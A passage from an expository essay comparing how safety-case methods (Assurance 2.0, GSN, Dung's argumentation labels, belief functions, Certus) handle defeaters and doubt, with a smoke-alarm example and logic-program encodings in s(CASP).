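the light is faulty ⊃ R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ … ∨ Rₙ

In words, the light can be faulty only for one of the reasons listed. If this is true and every reason is false, the light is not faulty. The conclusion therefore depends on the list being complete, which the developers have to justify separately.

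Adding that claim as a sideclaim would not be enough, because the published rule would still make the parent unsupported. One solution is to add a rule that the parent is false if every subclaim is false, the sideclaim is true, and the developers have marked that sideclaim as establishing completeness.

Under the existing rules, the developers could also solve this by attaching a second exact defeater, "The light is not faulty", to "The light is faulty". Beneath it they would argue that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all sound, with a sideclaim that nothing else could be wrong. The new defeater would then be true, making "The light is faulty" false and the top claim true. But this is just the ordinary positive argument for the light, placed under two negations. The tool would also ignore the original list of reasons, because an exact defeater now points to the claim above that list.

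### Is the list complete?

Even if the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all sound, the light won't work while the circuit breaker is off. How hard it is to show that a list is complete depends on what is on it. For the four-block program, one doubt is that the developers missed a block. A tool can check this because the program is finite and can be inspected. For the keypad, the corresponding doubt is that the developers missed a design error that could confuse users. Inspecting the keypad can't completely rule this out, because whether users get confused depends on what they do with it.

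Developers can make any list complete by adding an item for everything else. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* includes such an item in an argument based on static analysis. The analysis found no coding errors, but the system could still be unreliable because of "other kinds of errors", such as faults in timing, specifications or the user interface. Refuting this item is as hard as showing that the list was complete without it.

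Diemert and his coauthors acknowledge that listing doubts only changes the question to "Have all doubts been identified?", which needs its own argument. Suppose engineers have analyzed how each part of a system could fail. They might argue that the list of failures is complete because experienced people followed a systematic method. Diemert and his coauthors accept that some doubt will remain, and want the developers to report it as a risk. Under the three-verdict scheme, the developers could attach the objection "The list omits a danger" to the completeness claim and accept it as a residual risk, and the top claim could then be true.

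The Baconian count gives too little weight to the possibility that the list of dangers is incomplete. In the original method, every inference rule has at least one doubt of its own. This is the obvious one for a list of dangers, but it counts the same as any other doubt. If developers eliminate 99 specific dangers but cannot show that their list is complete, their count is 99|100, which looks excellent even though the list could be missing any number of dangers.

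### Positive or eliminative?

Positive arguments have the same problem, since most of them also rely on a complete list of hazards. If an eliminative argument uses the same list, its premises are the same too:

the list is complete ∧ ¬R₁ ∧ ¬R₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Rₙ ⊃ the system is safe

Refuting "The system is unsafe" establishes only that the system is not unsafe, so the eliminative argument needs one extra step to conclude that the system is safe. Classical logic allows this step because the two negations cancel out. Bloomfield and colleagues rely on this principle when they count a claim as true because its exact defeater is false.

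Intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians prefer, rejects the principle as a general rule. In this logic, refuting a claim's denial is not always enough to prove the claim. For example, suppose someone shows that "No setting of this valve is safe" leads to a contradiction. A classical logician would conclude that some setting is safe, but an intuitionist would want to know which one. The operator would also need to know this to set the valve safely.

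This objection matters less if "safe" only means "not dangerous". Even intuitionists accept that three negations reduce to one, so refuting "The system is not safe" shows that it is not dangerous. The objection matters more when the top claim is that something specific exists, such as a procedure that will shut down the reactor. In most safety cases, an incomplete list of dangers is probably a much bigger problem than double negation.

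The two kinds of argument can share their premises, so the practical question is which one makes people search harder for missing dangers. Diemert and his coauthors cite the Nimrod as an example of how confirmation bias can harm a safety case. They argue that traditional notations give doubt little prominence, which makes people less likely to question the claims and evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues expect several layers of review to remove undue optimism from a positive case, at least where regulation or a formal process requires those reviews. But they accept that contrary arguments can help, and they leave developers free to use an exact defeater near the top of the case or to avoid the method altogether.

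A positive argument can also help readers by explaining how the design keeps the system safe, which a long list of refuted dangers may leave them to work out for themselves. Diemert and his coauthors have moved partway toward the positive style by letting developers support a claim with subclaims, which the original version of eliminative argumentation did not allow. They made this change because complex claims are easier to argue in parts.

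## One dispute under other schemes: GSN, argument labelling and belief functions

Positive and eliminative arguments both need a rule for what an objection does to the claim it challenges. Assurance 2.0 has one such rule, and other schemes have different ones. A small dispute is enough to make them disagree. Suppose an installer fits a smoke alarm in a family's house and measures how loud it is in each bedroom. People then make three claims:

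- A: The alarm will wake everyone in the house. The sound measurements support this.
- D1: The installer measured the sound with the bedroom doors open. The installer's own notes support this, and the family sleeps with the doors shut.
- D2: Those notes may be from another house. Nobody has offered any support for this.

D1 is an objection to A, and D2 is a bare doubt about D1.

Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, D2 is unsupported because it has nothing beneath it. That makes D1 unsupported too, although the notes would otherwise have made it true, and A is unsupported because nobody has refuted D1. A would be unsupported even without D2, so D2 doesn't change the verdict on the claim about the alarm. Its only effect is that somebody should now check the notes before repeating the measurements.

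The doubt would matter more if D1 were an exact defeater, such as "The alarm will not wake everyone", supported by a fire drill in which a child slept through the alarm. A would then be false, and a bare doubt about the drill would be enough to move A back to unsupported.

### Challenges in GSN

In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a goal is a claim and a solution is a reference to evidence. Its Dialectic Extension, which adds objections, appeared in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). An objection is a goal or solution with a dashed "challenges" arrow pointing to its target. If the objection succeeds, users draw an X over the target to mark it as defeated.

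A challenge can target any element of the diagram or any link between elements, including another challenge. A critic who doubts the notes can therefore challenge D1 itself, while one who accepts that the doors were open but thinks they are too thin to matter can challenge the arrow from D1 to A.

Assurance 2.0 cannot represent the second kind of reply, because a defeater points directly at its target with no argument step between them. Bloomfield and colleagues think it is enough to let defeaters point at nodes. But a person who thinks D1 is true but irrelevant has to set it aside by hand, whereas in GSN they can include their reason in the diagram.

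The working group warns users to choose carefully what they challenge, because it is easy to challenge good evidence when the fault is in what someone inferred from it. The sound measurements, for example, may be accurate for a house with open doors. If several goals jointly support another, GSN treats the inference as indivisible, so a critic cannot challenge it one link at a time. The critic first has to insert a "strategy", an element that describes the inference, and then challenge that.

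The effect of a bare doubt in GSN depends on which part of the standard one follows. In the part that defines the notation, a challenge made by a goal is complete only when an argument and evidence support it. D2 has no support, so D1 should not get a cross. D1 has support, so A probably should get one, although the standard doesn't say whether to wait until D2 is settled.

Later guidance in the standard has an example that uses a different process, in which drawing a challenge is enough to defeat its target. D2 then defeats D1, and A becomes valid again. The working group says this process is not definitive and another could require further steps to resolve the doubt. A team that uses the extension therefore has to agree on what a cross means.

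### Why GSN leaves the spread of defeat to experts

Once a cross is in place, somebody has to decide how it affects the goals above. The working group calls this "a matter for expert judgement" and expects people to revise the argument at that point more often than they trace the effects through it. It asks them to record their reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram.

In one of its examples, a goal is supported by three subgoals, which might concern the product, the process that made it and its record in the field. Counter-evidence defeats one subgoal. The experts decide that the main goal is still valid, but with weaker support. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, the main goal would be unsupported, just as if all three subgoals had failed.

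This difference arises because a link means different things in the two methods. Steps in Assurance 2.0 are meant to be deductive, so the parent claim needs every subclaim and losing one breaks the argument. GSN also lets users support a goal with several partial reasons, and losing one may do little harm to the argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes the meaning of GSN diagrams as still largely informal, including how they treat uncertainty and conflicting evidence. A fixed rule for spreading defeat would be wrong for many of the diagrams people draw.

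The working group admits that relying on judgment may give varying results. The lack of a third verdict also causes problems. In another of the group's examples, a successful challenge shows that two goals are not enough to support the one above them. The experts still consider the upper goal true, so it stays "valid" and has no cross, but under the standard it is now "unsupported" and somebody must resolve this. The diagram still shows the goal as an unmarked rectangle, whereas Assurance 2.0 would show the change in the verdict itself.

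### In, out and undecided

A fixed rule is available from argumentation theory, a field that studies which arguments survive when several compete. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed a very abstract version, in which each argument is a point on a graph and the only relation between arguments is attack. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it through labels, which follow three rules:

- An argument is "in" (accepted) if and only if every argument that attacks it is out.
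- An argument is "out" (rejected) if and only if at least one argument that attacks it is in.
- Any other argument is "undecided".

In the dispute about the alarm, D2 attacks D1 and D1 attacks A. Nothing attacks D2, so all its attackers are trivially out, and D2 is in. D1 has an attacker that is in, so D1 is out. D1 is A's only attacker, so A is in. Logicians say that D2 has "reinstated" A. A family that relied on this result would trust the alarm because someone had wondered whether some notes came from the right house.

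The notes don't affect the labels because Dung's graph cannot represent support. An argument in the graph is accepted until somebody attacks it, whereas a claim in Assurance 2.0 is unsupported until somebody argues for it. The GSN standard's guidance has the same effect as Dung's rules where it lets any challenge defeat its target.

A defender of Dung could fairly reply that D2 gives no reason, so it isn't an argument and should never have been on the graph. Without D2, D1 is in and A is out, which is more sensible. But somebody then has to decide what counts as an argument before the rules apply, and the record no longer shows the doubt.

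Dung's rules can also come close to the Assurance 2.0 verdicts if the graph includes one more arrow, from D2 to itself. D2 can't be in, because it would then have an attacker that is in. It can't be out either, because its only attacker would then be out as well. So D2 is undecided, and so are D1 and A. "Undecided" here corresponds to "unsupported" in Assurance 2.0, and a bare doubt suspends an objection without refuting it. The match is incomplete, because a well-supported objection that nobody has attacked still makes A out, whereas in Assurance 2.0 an exploratory defeater can only make A unsupported.

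### From Carneades to Astah GSN

Later systems allow support as well as attack. Carneades, which Bloomfield and Rushby also describe, has arguments for and against a claim and lets users weight the premises, then choose a standard of proof. Under "preponderance of the evidence", a claim succeeds if at least one accepted argument for it weighs more than any accepted argument against it.

Suppose the family gives the sound measurements a weight of 6, the installer's notes 8 and the bare doubt 1. The notes outweigh the doubt, so D1 succeeds. If D1 counts against A with the weight of the notes, it outweighs the measurements, and A fails. This is a third answer to the same dispute, and it depends on the weights the family chose.

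According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Takai and Kido built on these ideas for assurance cases, and the commercial tool Astah GSN implements their work. GSN users therefore have at least one alternative to expert judgment, though Bloomfield and colleagues describe it as more complex reasoning than the standard's own extension.

Bloomfield and Rushby decided against all of these methods for Assurance 2.0, mainly because argumentation theory and the related "nonmonotonic" logics are for working out what people can conclude while a disagreement continues. In a nonmonotonic logic, new information can cancel a conclusion, as when someone infers that Tweety can fly because she is a bird and then learns that she is a penguin. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this kind of reasoning to an emergency room doctor who keeps revising a diagnosis as test results arrive. They want to know which parts of a safety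 argument are in dispute, so that somebody can settle the dispute before the system goes into use, and they don't want to conclude anything from the argument while objections remain.

This is a good reason not to let weights decide whether a system is safe, but a less convincing reason to set Dung's rules aside. Bloomfield and Rushby call the idea of an argument being in or out useful, but they find no direct application for the theory's methods. Yet they also say they want to know how much of an argument a defeater casts into doubt and how much a counter-defeater repairs, and reinstatement is a rule for determining that. The real obstacle, as the smoke alarm illustrates, is that the labels repair too much. The comparison with the doctor also fits some safety decisions. If a new objection appears when an aircraft is already in service, its operator has to decide whether to fly tomorrow, before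 anybody can settle the dispute.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Another approach replaces each verdict with three numbers. In ordinary probability, a claim with a 50% chance of being true has a 50% chance of being false, whether it is about a coin that someone has tossed a thousand times or something that nobody has investigated. Dempster-Shafer theory, also called the theory of belief functions, separates these cases by dividing a total of 1 among belief (evidence for the claim), disbelief (evidence against it) and uncertainty (what the evidence does not settle). The claim that the well-tested coin will land heads gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while a claim that nobody has investigated gets 0, 0 and 1.

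Belief, disbelief and uncertainty resemble the three verdicts, with uncertainty corresponding to "unsupported". *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche, 2015) fixed disbelief at zero and used only belief and uncertainty. Like the old two-verdict scheme, its model could represent a claim as unsupported but not as wrong. Guiochet's group at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS now uses all three quantities (LAAS-CNRS, *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*).

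Some people who use the three numbers mix uncertainty with disbelief. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) reports a calculation in which a safety argument has a belief of 0.4, a disbelief of 0.56 and an uncertainty of 0.03. After engineers rule out 20 more defeaters, belief rises to 0.73 and disbelief falls to 0.24, while uncertainty stays the same. The figures fit a count of 60 defeaters, of which the engineers had ruled out 25 at first and 45 later, with each number divided by 62. On that reading, every defeater not yet ruled out adds to disbelief, even if nobody has looked at it. This is a Baconian count in another form, and it would treat a bare doubt like D2 as evidence against its target.

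### Forward and reverse rules

Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024) present the most developed model for safety cases in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*. They write the relation between premises and conclusion as logical expressions, attach a degree of uncertainty to each expression, and derive a formula for the conclusion. An earlier paper, *Uncertainty Elicitation and Propagation in GSN Models of Assurance Cases*, argues for starting with logic because a formula for passing numbers up an argument has no justification unless somebody has said what the links mean.

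The simplest case has one premise and one conclusion. Suppose the premise has a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1. A forward rule says that if the premise is true, the conclusion is true, and experts give this rule a strength of 0.9. If the evidence for the premise and for the rule is independent, the numbers multiply:

belief in the conclusion = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

The disbelief is zero, because a forward rule can never add disbelief in the conclusion. The remaining 0.46 is uncertainty, made up of the 0.3 of disbelief in the premise, the 0.1 of uncertainty about it, and 0.06 for the chance that the premise is true but the rule does not hold.

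Experts can add a reverse rule, which says that if the premise is false, the conclusion is false. With a strength of 0.8, it gives

disbelief in the conclusion = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

Belief stays at 0.54, and uncertainty falls to 0.22.

The forward rule by itself does what Assurance 2.0 does with a false subclaim. Evidence against the premise never becomes evidence against the conclusion, since that would be denying the antecedent, so it turns into uncertainty. The reverse rule supplies the missing "only if". The table gives belief, disbelief and uncertainty in the conclusion, in that order, for the premise above and for one that is certainly false:

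| Rules in the step | Premise at 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Premise certainly false |
|---|---|---|
| Forward 0.9 | 0.54, 0, 0.46 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Forward 0.9 and reverse 0.8 | 0.54, 0.24, 0.22 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 |
| Forward 1 and reverse 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0 |

The last column contains both of the Assurance 2.0 results. With only a forward rule, the conclusion is wholly uncertain, or unsupported. With both rules at full strength, premise and conclusion are equivalent, and the conclusion is false. Assurance 2.0 reaches that result only through an exact defeater. The row between them, which has no counterpart in Assurance 2.0, covers the common case where a failed subclaim is good but inconclusive evidence that the parent claim is wrong.

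*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) lists the extra inputs that steps with several premises need. Users choose how the premises combine, for instance by "and" or by "or". They then set a forward and a reverse strength for each premise, and one more reverse rule for what follows if all the premises are false.

The earlier example of system S, in which either of two units can keep S safe, needs this last rule. One failed unit doesn't show that S is unsafe but two do, so each unit's own reverse strength can be zero while the collective rule can be strong. Suppose one unit fails and experts still believe to degree 0.99 that the other works. With an "or" and forward rules of strength 1, the belief that S is safe is then 0.99, whereas the default calculation in Assurance 2.0 gives zero. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*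 also counts handling redundant premises as an advantage of belief functions, but recommends that reviewers first assess the soundness of the case separately.

This scheme requires a great deal of form-filling. A step with three premises takes eight inputs: the choice of combination, six strengths and the collective reverse rule. Experts also rate each claim at the bottom of the argument on two five-point scales, one for how acceptable the claim is and one for how sure they are of that decision.

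The numbers may also look more exact than the opinions behind them. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* calls them "often a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs" and outlines a non-numerical substitute. Idmessaoud and his coauthors also include a purely qualitative version in their 2024 paper.

### The smoke alarm in numbers

In the alarm dispute, suppose the installer's notes give D1 a belief of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.3. D2 comes with no evidence, so all of its weight is uncertainty, and combining it with the notes leaves D1's belief at 0.7. A bare doubt defeats an objection under Dung's rules and suspends it in Assurance 2.0, but with belief functions it has no effect until somebody assigns it a belief above zero.

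The effect of D1 on A depends on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose the sound measurements support A with a strength of 0.8. If they count except where there is evidence for D1, the belief in A is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the remaining 0.76 is uncertainty. If they count only where there is evidence *against* D1, the belief in A is zero, because there is no such evidence. Assurance 2.0 takes the second approach for all exploratory defeaters, which is safer for serious objections but gives trivial ones the same power.

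### Defeaters in Certus

The last scheme uses words instead of numbers and lets the people writing a case write their own rules. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, argue that engineers make little use of numerical methods, partly because nobody can say why a confidence of 0.93 is enough and 0.92 is not, and that few such methods can handle defeaters.

Users of Certus rate each piece of evidence on a scale from "zero" through "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high" to "certain". Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a range with soft edges. In one example, "high" fully covers degrees of confidence from 0.6 to 0.8, and partly covers those from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9. For each step of the argument, the author writes a short list of cases that determine the rating of the parent claim.

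Diemert and Weber demonstrate this on part of a safety case for a car's adaptive cruise control. One claim depends on two others: that the cruise control behaves well within its known scope, and that it has no unknown interactions with the rest of the car. If confidence in the second is at least "high", the parent claim takes the rating of the first. Otherwise it takes the lower of the two ratings. An assessor can read and dispute this rule more easily than a formula with many weights.

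A defeater in Certus is a negative premise, and users rate how credible it is. A rating of "low" means the doubt is not very credible but nobody can entirely rule it out. Before calculating anything, the software checks the author's rules against 12 general requirements for handling defeaters.

One of the ready-made operations in the example rates a claim whose only support is an answered objection. It gives the claim the opposite of the defeater's rating, but never more than "high". Diemert and Weber argue that resolving doubts can add only limited confidence without positive evidence. Assurance 2.0 sets no such limit when developers refute an exact defeater.

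In Certus, every path through an argument needs a rating somewhere, so a reviewer must rate the doubt, D2. Suppose the reviewer rates it "very low" and rates both the notes and the sound measurements "high". The author might write that D1 takes the rating of the notes unless D2 is at least "medium", and that A takes the lower of the measurements' rating and the opposite of D1's rating. D1 is then "high" and A is "low". With different rules, the same diagram could give a different result, so anyone comparing two Certus assessments has to compare the rules too.

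In this version of the language, "zero" means only that there is no confidence in a claim, whether because nobody has investigated it or because the evidence has refuted it. Diemert's 2026 thesis, which develops the language further, rates how possible a claim is as well as how necessary. This distinguishes the two cases, because in possibility theory an uninvestigated claim is entirely possible and not at all necessary, while a refuted claim is not possible.

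The results for the alarm, with the ratings and strengths used above, are as follows:

| Scheme | D1 | A | What the bare doubt does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance 2.0 | unsupported | unsupported | suspends D1 |
| GSN, if any challenge defeats its target | defeated | valid | restores A |
| GSN, if a challenge needs support | not defeated | probably defeated | awaits a decision |
| Dung's labels | out | in | restores A |
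| Belief functions | 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 0.24, 0, 0.76 or 0, 0, 1 | nothing |
| Certus | high | low | nothing, while its rating is "very low" |

In two of the six rows, the family could rely on the alarm. For a safety decision, that is enough to rule out any scheme in which an unsupported remark can cancel a supported objection. The choice among the others is less clear. Assurance 2.0 ensures that somebody investigates D2, but it suspends an objection that is probably right. Belief functions keep the objection at full strength but do not remind anyone to check the notes.

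### Good evidence on both sides

The schemes also differ in how they treat a claim that has strong evidence both for and against it. Suppose nobody raises D2, the sound measurements are excellent, and the child who slept through the fire drill is strong evidence that the alarm will not wake everyone.

In Assurance 2.0, A is judged false if the developers attach the result of the drill as an exact defeater, and the tool ignores the measurements while that defeater is in place. If they attach it as an exploratory defeater, A is unsupported, the same verdict it would have if nobody had measured anything. The case still contains both bodies of evidence, and the verdict on the defeater shows that the objection is serious, but A's own verdict does not show the conflict. In GSN, A either gets a cross or stays in the argument with "weakened" support, depending on who is judging.

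Dung's labels depend on which arguments attack which. If only the drill attacks the claim, A is out. If the measurements also count as an attack on the conclusion from the drill, the two arguments attack each other, and the rules allow three labellings: either argument can be in with the other out, or both can be undecided. A cautious reader would label both undecided, which at least shows that neither argument prevails.

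Certus has a ready-made rule for merging ratings. It scores them from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", counts defeaters as negative and takes the average. A "high" premise scores 4 and a "high" defeater −4, so the parent claim is rated "zero", as if it had no support. The rule also gives an odd result if the average includes defeaters that somebody has already refuted. A "very high" premise next to a defeater rated "zero" would score (5 + 0) / 2, which rounds down to 2, or "low". Authors can avoid both results by writing their own cases instead of using this rule.

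Belief functions can measure the conflict, but users may then throw the measurement away. Let the sound measurements support A with a strength of 0.8, and let the drill support its negation with a strength of 0.7. Dempster's rule, the theory's standard way of combining independent evidence, first multiplies the figures:

| Sound measurements | Fire drill | Product | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| support A (0.8) | leaves it open (0.3) | 0.24 | A is true |
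| leave it open (0.2) | supports not-A (0.7) | 0.14 | A is false |
| leave it open (0.2) | leaves it open (0.3) | 0.06 | unknown |
| support A (0.8) | supports not-A (0.7) | 0.56 | contradiction |

More than half of the total, 0.56, is on a contradiction. The rule discards that part and scales up the rest to total 1, which gives a belief of 0.55, a disbelief of 0.32 and an uncertainty of 0.14. These figures are fairly close to the 0.54, 0.24 and 0.22 in the earlier example, which had one doubtful premise and no conflict. An assessor who sees only the final figures would have no reason to suspect that the measurements and the drill cannot both be right about the alarm, so the report should also include the 0.56.

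## Computing the verdicts with a logic program

A person can work out the verdicts on a smoke alarm by hand, but a case with hundreds of claims and several levels of defeater needs software. Bloomfield and colleagues show how to turn the Assurance 2.0 rules into a logic program, a list of facts and rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Programmers could easily build the same rules directly into the Clarissa tool, but a logic program would also allow other kinds of automated analysis.

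### From an argument step to a rule

Each step in an argument is an implication, which is equivalent to an "or" sentence:

parent claim ∨ ¬sideclaim ∨ ¬subclaim₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬subclaimₙ

Only the parent claim is not negated. Logic programming languages such as Prolog can run sentences of this form as rules. With two subclaims, the rule is

```
parent_claim :- sideclaim, subclaim1, subclaim2.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The part before the symbol is the head of the rule and the part after it is the body. A head with no body is a fact.

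If the program can prove everything in a rule's body, it has proved the head, but the rule has no effect if something in the body is false. A logic program therefore cannot deny the antecedent by accident, because a failed subclaim makes the parent false only if somebody writes a separate rule for that.

The program also misses an inference that classical logic allows. Suppose an electrician's new light does not come on, so the claim that it is OK is false. If the step beneath that claim is deductive, at least one of its premises must be false too. The program cannot infer this because its rules run only from body to head. The missed inference is a reason to let some doubt spread downward, although logic alone does not identify the faulty premise.

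### Proved false, or merely not proved

Rules like the one above can only prove claims true. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore use answer set programming, a kind of logic programming with two forms of negation. Strict negation, written `-p`, holds if the program can prove that p is false. Weak negation, written `not p`, holds if the program cannot prove p. For example, if nobody has examined the wiring, the program cannot prove that the wiring will soon fail or that it won't, so `not wiring_fails` and `not -wiring_fails` both hold.

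The three verdicts correspond to what the program can prove:

| Verdict on p | What the program can prove |
|---|---|
| true | `p` |
| false | `-p` |
| unsupported | neither |

The choice between the two negations determines whether an unproven objection can block a claim. When someone objects to a claim, the translation adds the condition `-defeater` to the rule for that claim, so the program must prove the objection false before it can prove the claim. If the condition were `not defeater`, the claim would stand unless somebody proved the objection. This weak negation suits general rules with exceptions, but in a safety case it would put the burden of proof on the critic.

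### The rules for each part of a case

A claim with nothing beneath it gets no rule, so the program cannot prove it or its negation. An assumption becomes

```
claim :- -defeater.
```

If nobody has objected, the condition drops out and the assumption is a fact. A true objection leaves the assumption unproved, not false.

An ordinary step becomes

```
parent_claim :- subclaims, sideclaims, -defeater.
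```

Here `subclaims` and `sideclaims` stand for lists of claims. The last condition covers objections to the parent claim and to the step, since both affect the same claim.

When test results strongly contradict a useful claim, the rule is

```
-useful_claim :- sideclaims, measured_claim, -defeater.
```

The minus sign in the head lets this rule prove a claim false. People still judge whether the evidence is strongly negative, and that judgment determines which rule goes into the program.

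An exact defeater needs two rules:

```
target_claim :- -defeater_claim.
-target_claim :- defeater_claim.
```

The first applies when the defeater is refuted, and the second when it is sustained.

The program must omit any older argument beneath the target. Otherwise it might prove the target from the old argument and the target's negation from the defeater, and an answer set program that proves both `p` and `-p` has no consistent solution.

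The published translation has no rule for a residual risk, which the scheme marks false, though the negated fact `-defeater.` would work. It also covers only "and" steps. Logic programs usually express "or" with a separate rule for each alternative.

### The bulb branch as a program

With those additions, the objection that the new light may soon fail, and the reply that its bulb is an LED, take ten lines:

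```
new_led.                        % evidence: the bulb is a new LED
long_life :- new_led.           % an LED is enough for a long life
long_life :- new_labeled_bulb.  % so is a 10,000-hour label
-wears_out :- long_life.        % exact defeater, if true
wears_out :- -long_life.        % exact defeater, if false
case_missing :- wears_out.      % any one of three failures
case_missing :- switch_fails.   % would sustain the objection
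case_missing :- wiring_fails.   % that the list is too short
list_complete :- -case_missing. % the sideclaim under objection
light_ok :- bulb_ok, switch_ok, wiring_ok, list_complete.
```

The full program would also include the facts that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK now. For brevity, the ninth line treats the sideclaim as an assumption.

Bloomfield and colleagues chose a solver called s(CASP), which starts from a question and works backward through the relevant rules. To prove `light_ok`, it would find the three facts and then need `list_complete`, which requires `-case_missing`. No rule has `-case_missing` as its head, so the proof fails. No rule has `-light_ok` as its head either, so the solver cannot prove the top claim false, and the claim is therefore unsupported.

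The solver can prove `-wears_out`, because the LED gives the bulb a long life. But it cannot prove `case_missing`. The first way to prove it requires `wears_out`, which requires `-long_life`, and the other two require failures that nobody has investigated.

Adding `-switch_fails.` and `-wiring_fails.` would not rescue the top claim, because there would still be no way to prove `-case_missing`. That would take one more rule, of the kind that eliminative arguments also need:

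```
-case_missing :- -wears_out, -switch_fails, -wiring_fails,
                 no_other_failures.
```

Here `no_other_failures` is the claim that the list is complete.

### Checking what the claims mean

This program treats `long_life` and `wears_out` only as labels. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) adds some of the missing meaning by writing claims in the form "object O has property P in environment E". Its example is an assurance case for ArduCopter, open-source software that flies drones. In the claim "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software, the property is "fit for purpose" and the environment is the intended environment.

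They then use s(CASP) to check six properties of the case:

| Property | What the check looks for |
|---|---|
| Indefeasible justification | whether the top claim follows, with no unresolved defeaters |
| Correct use of templates | whether each reusable template has the right properties, objects and evidence |
| Consistency | conflicting properties, such as "safe" and "hazardous" |
| Adequacy | whether the case includes every property that a claim requires |
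| Completeness | whether every object of one type has a required property |
| Compatible templates | templates that conflict when used together |

For the first check, the tool exports the top claim as a positive and a negative question. If s(CASP) cannot prove the claim, the negative question produces an explanation that lists the unresolved defeaters. Murugesan and colleagues use weak negation to explain such failures, so this result means the case has not established the claim, not that the claim is false.

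The completeness check required every assessment of ArduCopter to be finished, and it found no statement in the case that the security assessment was. The adequacy check required the software to meet its intent, be correct and be "innocuous", meaning that it does nothing unacceptable beyond its intended function. The paper shows output in which the third property is missing, but only to illustrate a failure. Murugesan and colleagues also applied their method to avionics and nuclear cases and report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases. The paper demonstrates that the method works, but not how well, because it does not report how many genuine faults the checks found or missed.

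The checks depend on rules that people write. Murugesan and colleagues imagine a testimonial that praises the driving of Tim, the boy in Holloway's tutorial, but mentions a minor accident missing from the official records. The accident contradicts the claim that Tim has had no accidents. Their program could detect the conflict only if somebody had recorded the accident as a property of Tim and written a rule that this property is incompatible with having had no accidents.

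The user also has to translate every claim by entering its objects, properties and environment and specifying how these relate. For example, two sets of requirements might be consistent with each other while only one is traceable to the design. Because this work is tedious, the team added language models that extract the information from the text.

Bloomfield (2024), in *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, reported that such translations were about 96% accurate on anonymized claims based on real cases. At that rate, a case with 100 claims would have about four wrong translations, and if the errors were independent, the chance of none would be less than 2%. Current language models would probably do better. Some of the failures came from claims too general to translate without more context. These failures can be useful because they can expose claims, such as "The light is OK", that may need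 a clearer definition before anyone argues for them.

### Has anyone built the third verdict?

Clarissa is built on ASCE, Adelard's commercial software for writing assurance cases. According to Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 delivers enhanced functionality, support for GSN v3*, the October 2022 release let users add defeaters, record responses to them, mark them as addressed and hide them. These features do not require software that can judge a claim false. In May 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that Clarissa/ASCE did not yet support refutational reasoning, although it could already export cases to s(CASP).

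The evidence since then is ambiguous. In September 2024, Varadarajan and colleagues wrote that Clarissa supported defeaters, including refutational reasoning, better than two rival tools, and they reprinted the translation rules that can prove a claim false. But they describe ASCE's own check for indefeasibility as a report of all unresolved defeaters, which does not require a verdict of false. Their separate table for exporting cases to s(CASP), which Murugesan and colleagues also print, has no rule with a negated head, so a program that followed only that table could not prove any claim false.

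As of late 2026, it is unclear whether Clarissa can assign all three verdicts. The rules have been published in a form that programmers could use, but this does not show that users have a working version. Bloomfield and Rushby write on their project page, updated in 2026, that Clarissa can check consistency, completeness and some aspects of a case's form, but they do not mention false verdicts. Adelard's current product page advertises automated checks of structure and a newer format aligned with Assurance 2.0. The company's news page, which runs into 2026, announces no release that adds refutational reasoning.

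### What people still have to decide

Software is especially useful when a case changes. Varadarajan and colleagues simulate an update that makes a program depend on a version of the log4j library with a known security vulnerability. Their system detects the changed files and reruns the security analysis, which shows that a required property no longer holds. It then generates a defeater with its own subcase and attaches it to the affected claim. This doesn't require a person to notice the problem, whereas the false claim about the Nimrod's fire suppression stayed in its safety case because nobody checked it.

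People still have to decide whether such an objection matters. For example, the program might never use the vulnerable part of the library. If the engineers can show this, they can refute the defeater, and the software can work out which claims are true again.

Users mark an exact defeater as the negation of its target by selecting an option, and Clarissa accepts their choice. Suppose they mark "The bulb came from a good shop" as the exact negation of "The bulb wears out". Given a receipt, s(CASP) could then prove that the bulb will not wear out, which would be unjustified even though every step followed the rules.

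The object-property-environment form could prevent some of these mistakes. A tool could require an exact defeater to have the same object and environment as its target but the opposite property. A wrong translation could still make two unrelated claims look like opposites, so someone would have to check the translations. Bloomfield similarly expects automation to shift reviewers' work toward judging whether reusable templates are relevant and valid, and how far to trust the tools.

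*LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes that language models review assurance cases directly, using prompts based on review rules. Such a model can assess what the sentences mean, which s(CASP) cannot, but its assessment may be wrong. A sensible combination would attach the model's objections to the case as defeaters, have people investigate them, and let the logic program calculate the verdicts.

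## A frontier AI safety case with many open doubts

A logic program can calculate the verdicts for thousands of objections in moments, but people have to investigate each objection. Barrett and colleagues address this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which applies Assurance 2.0 to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

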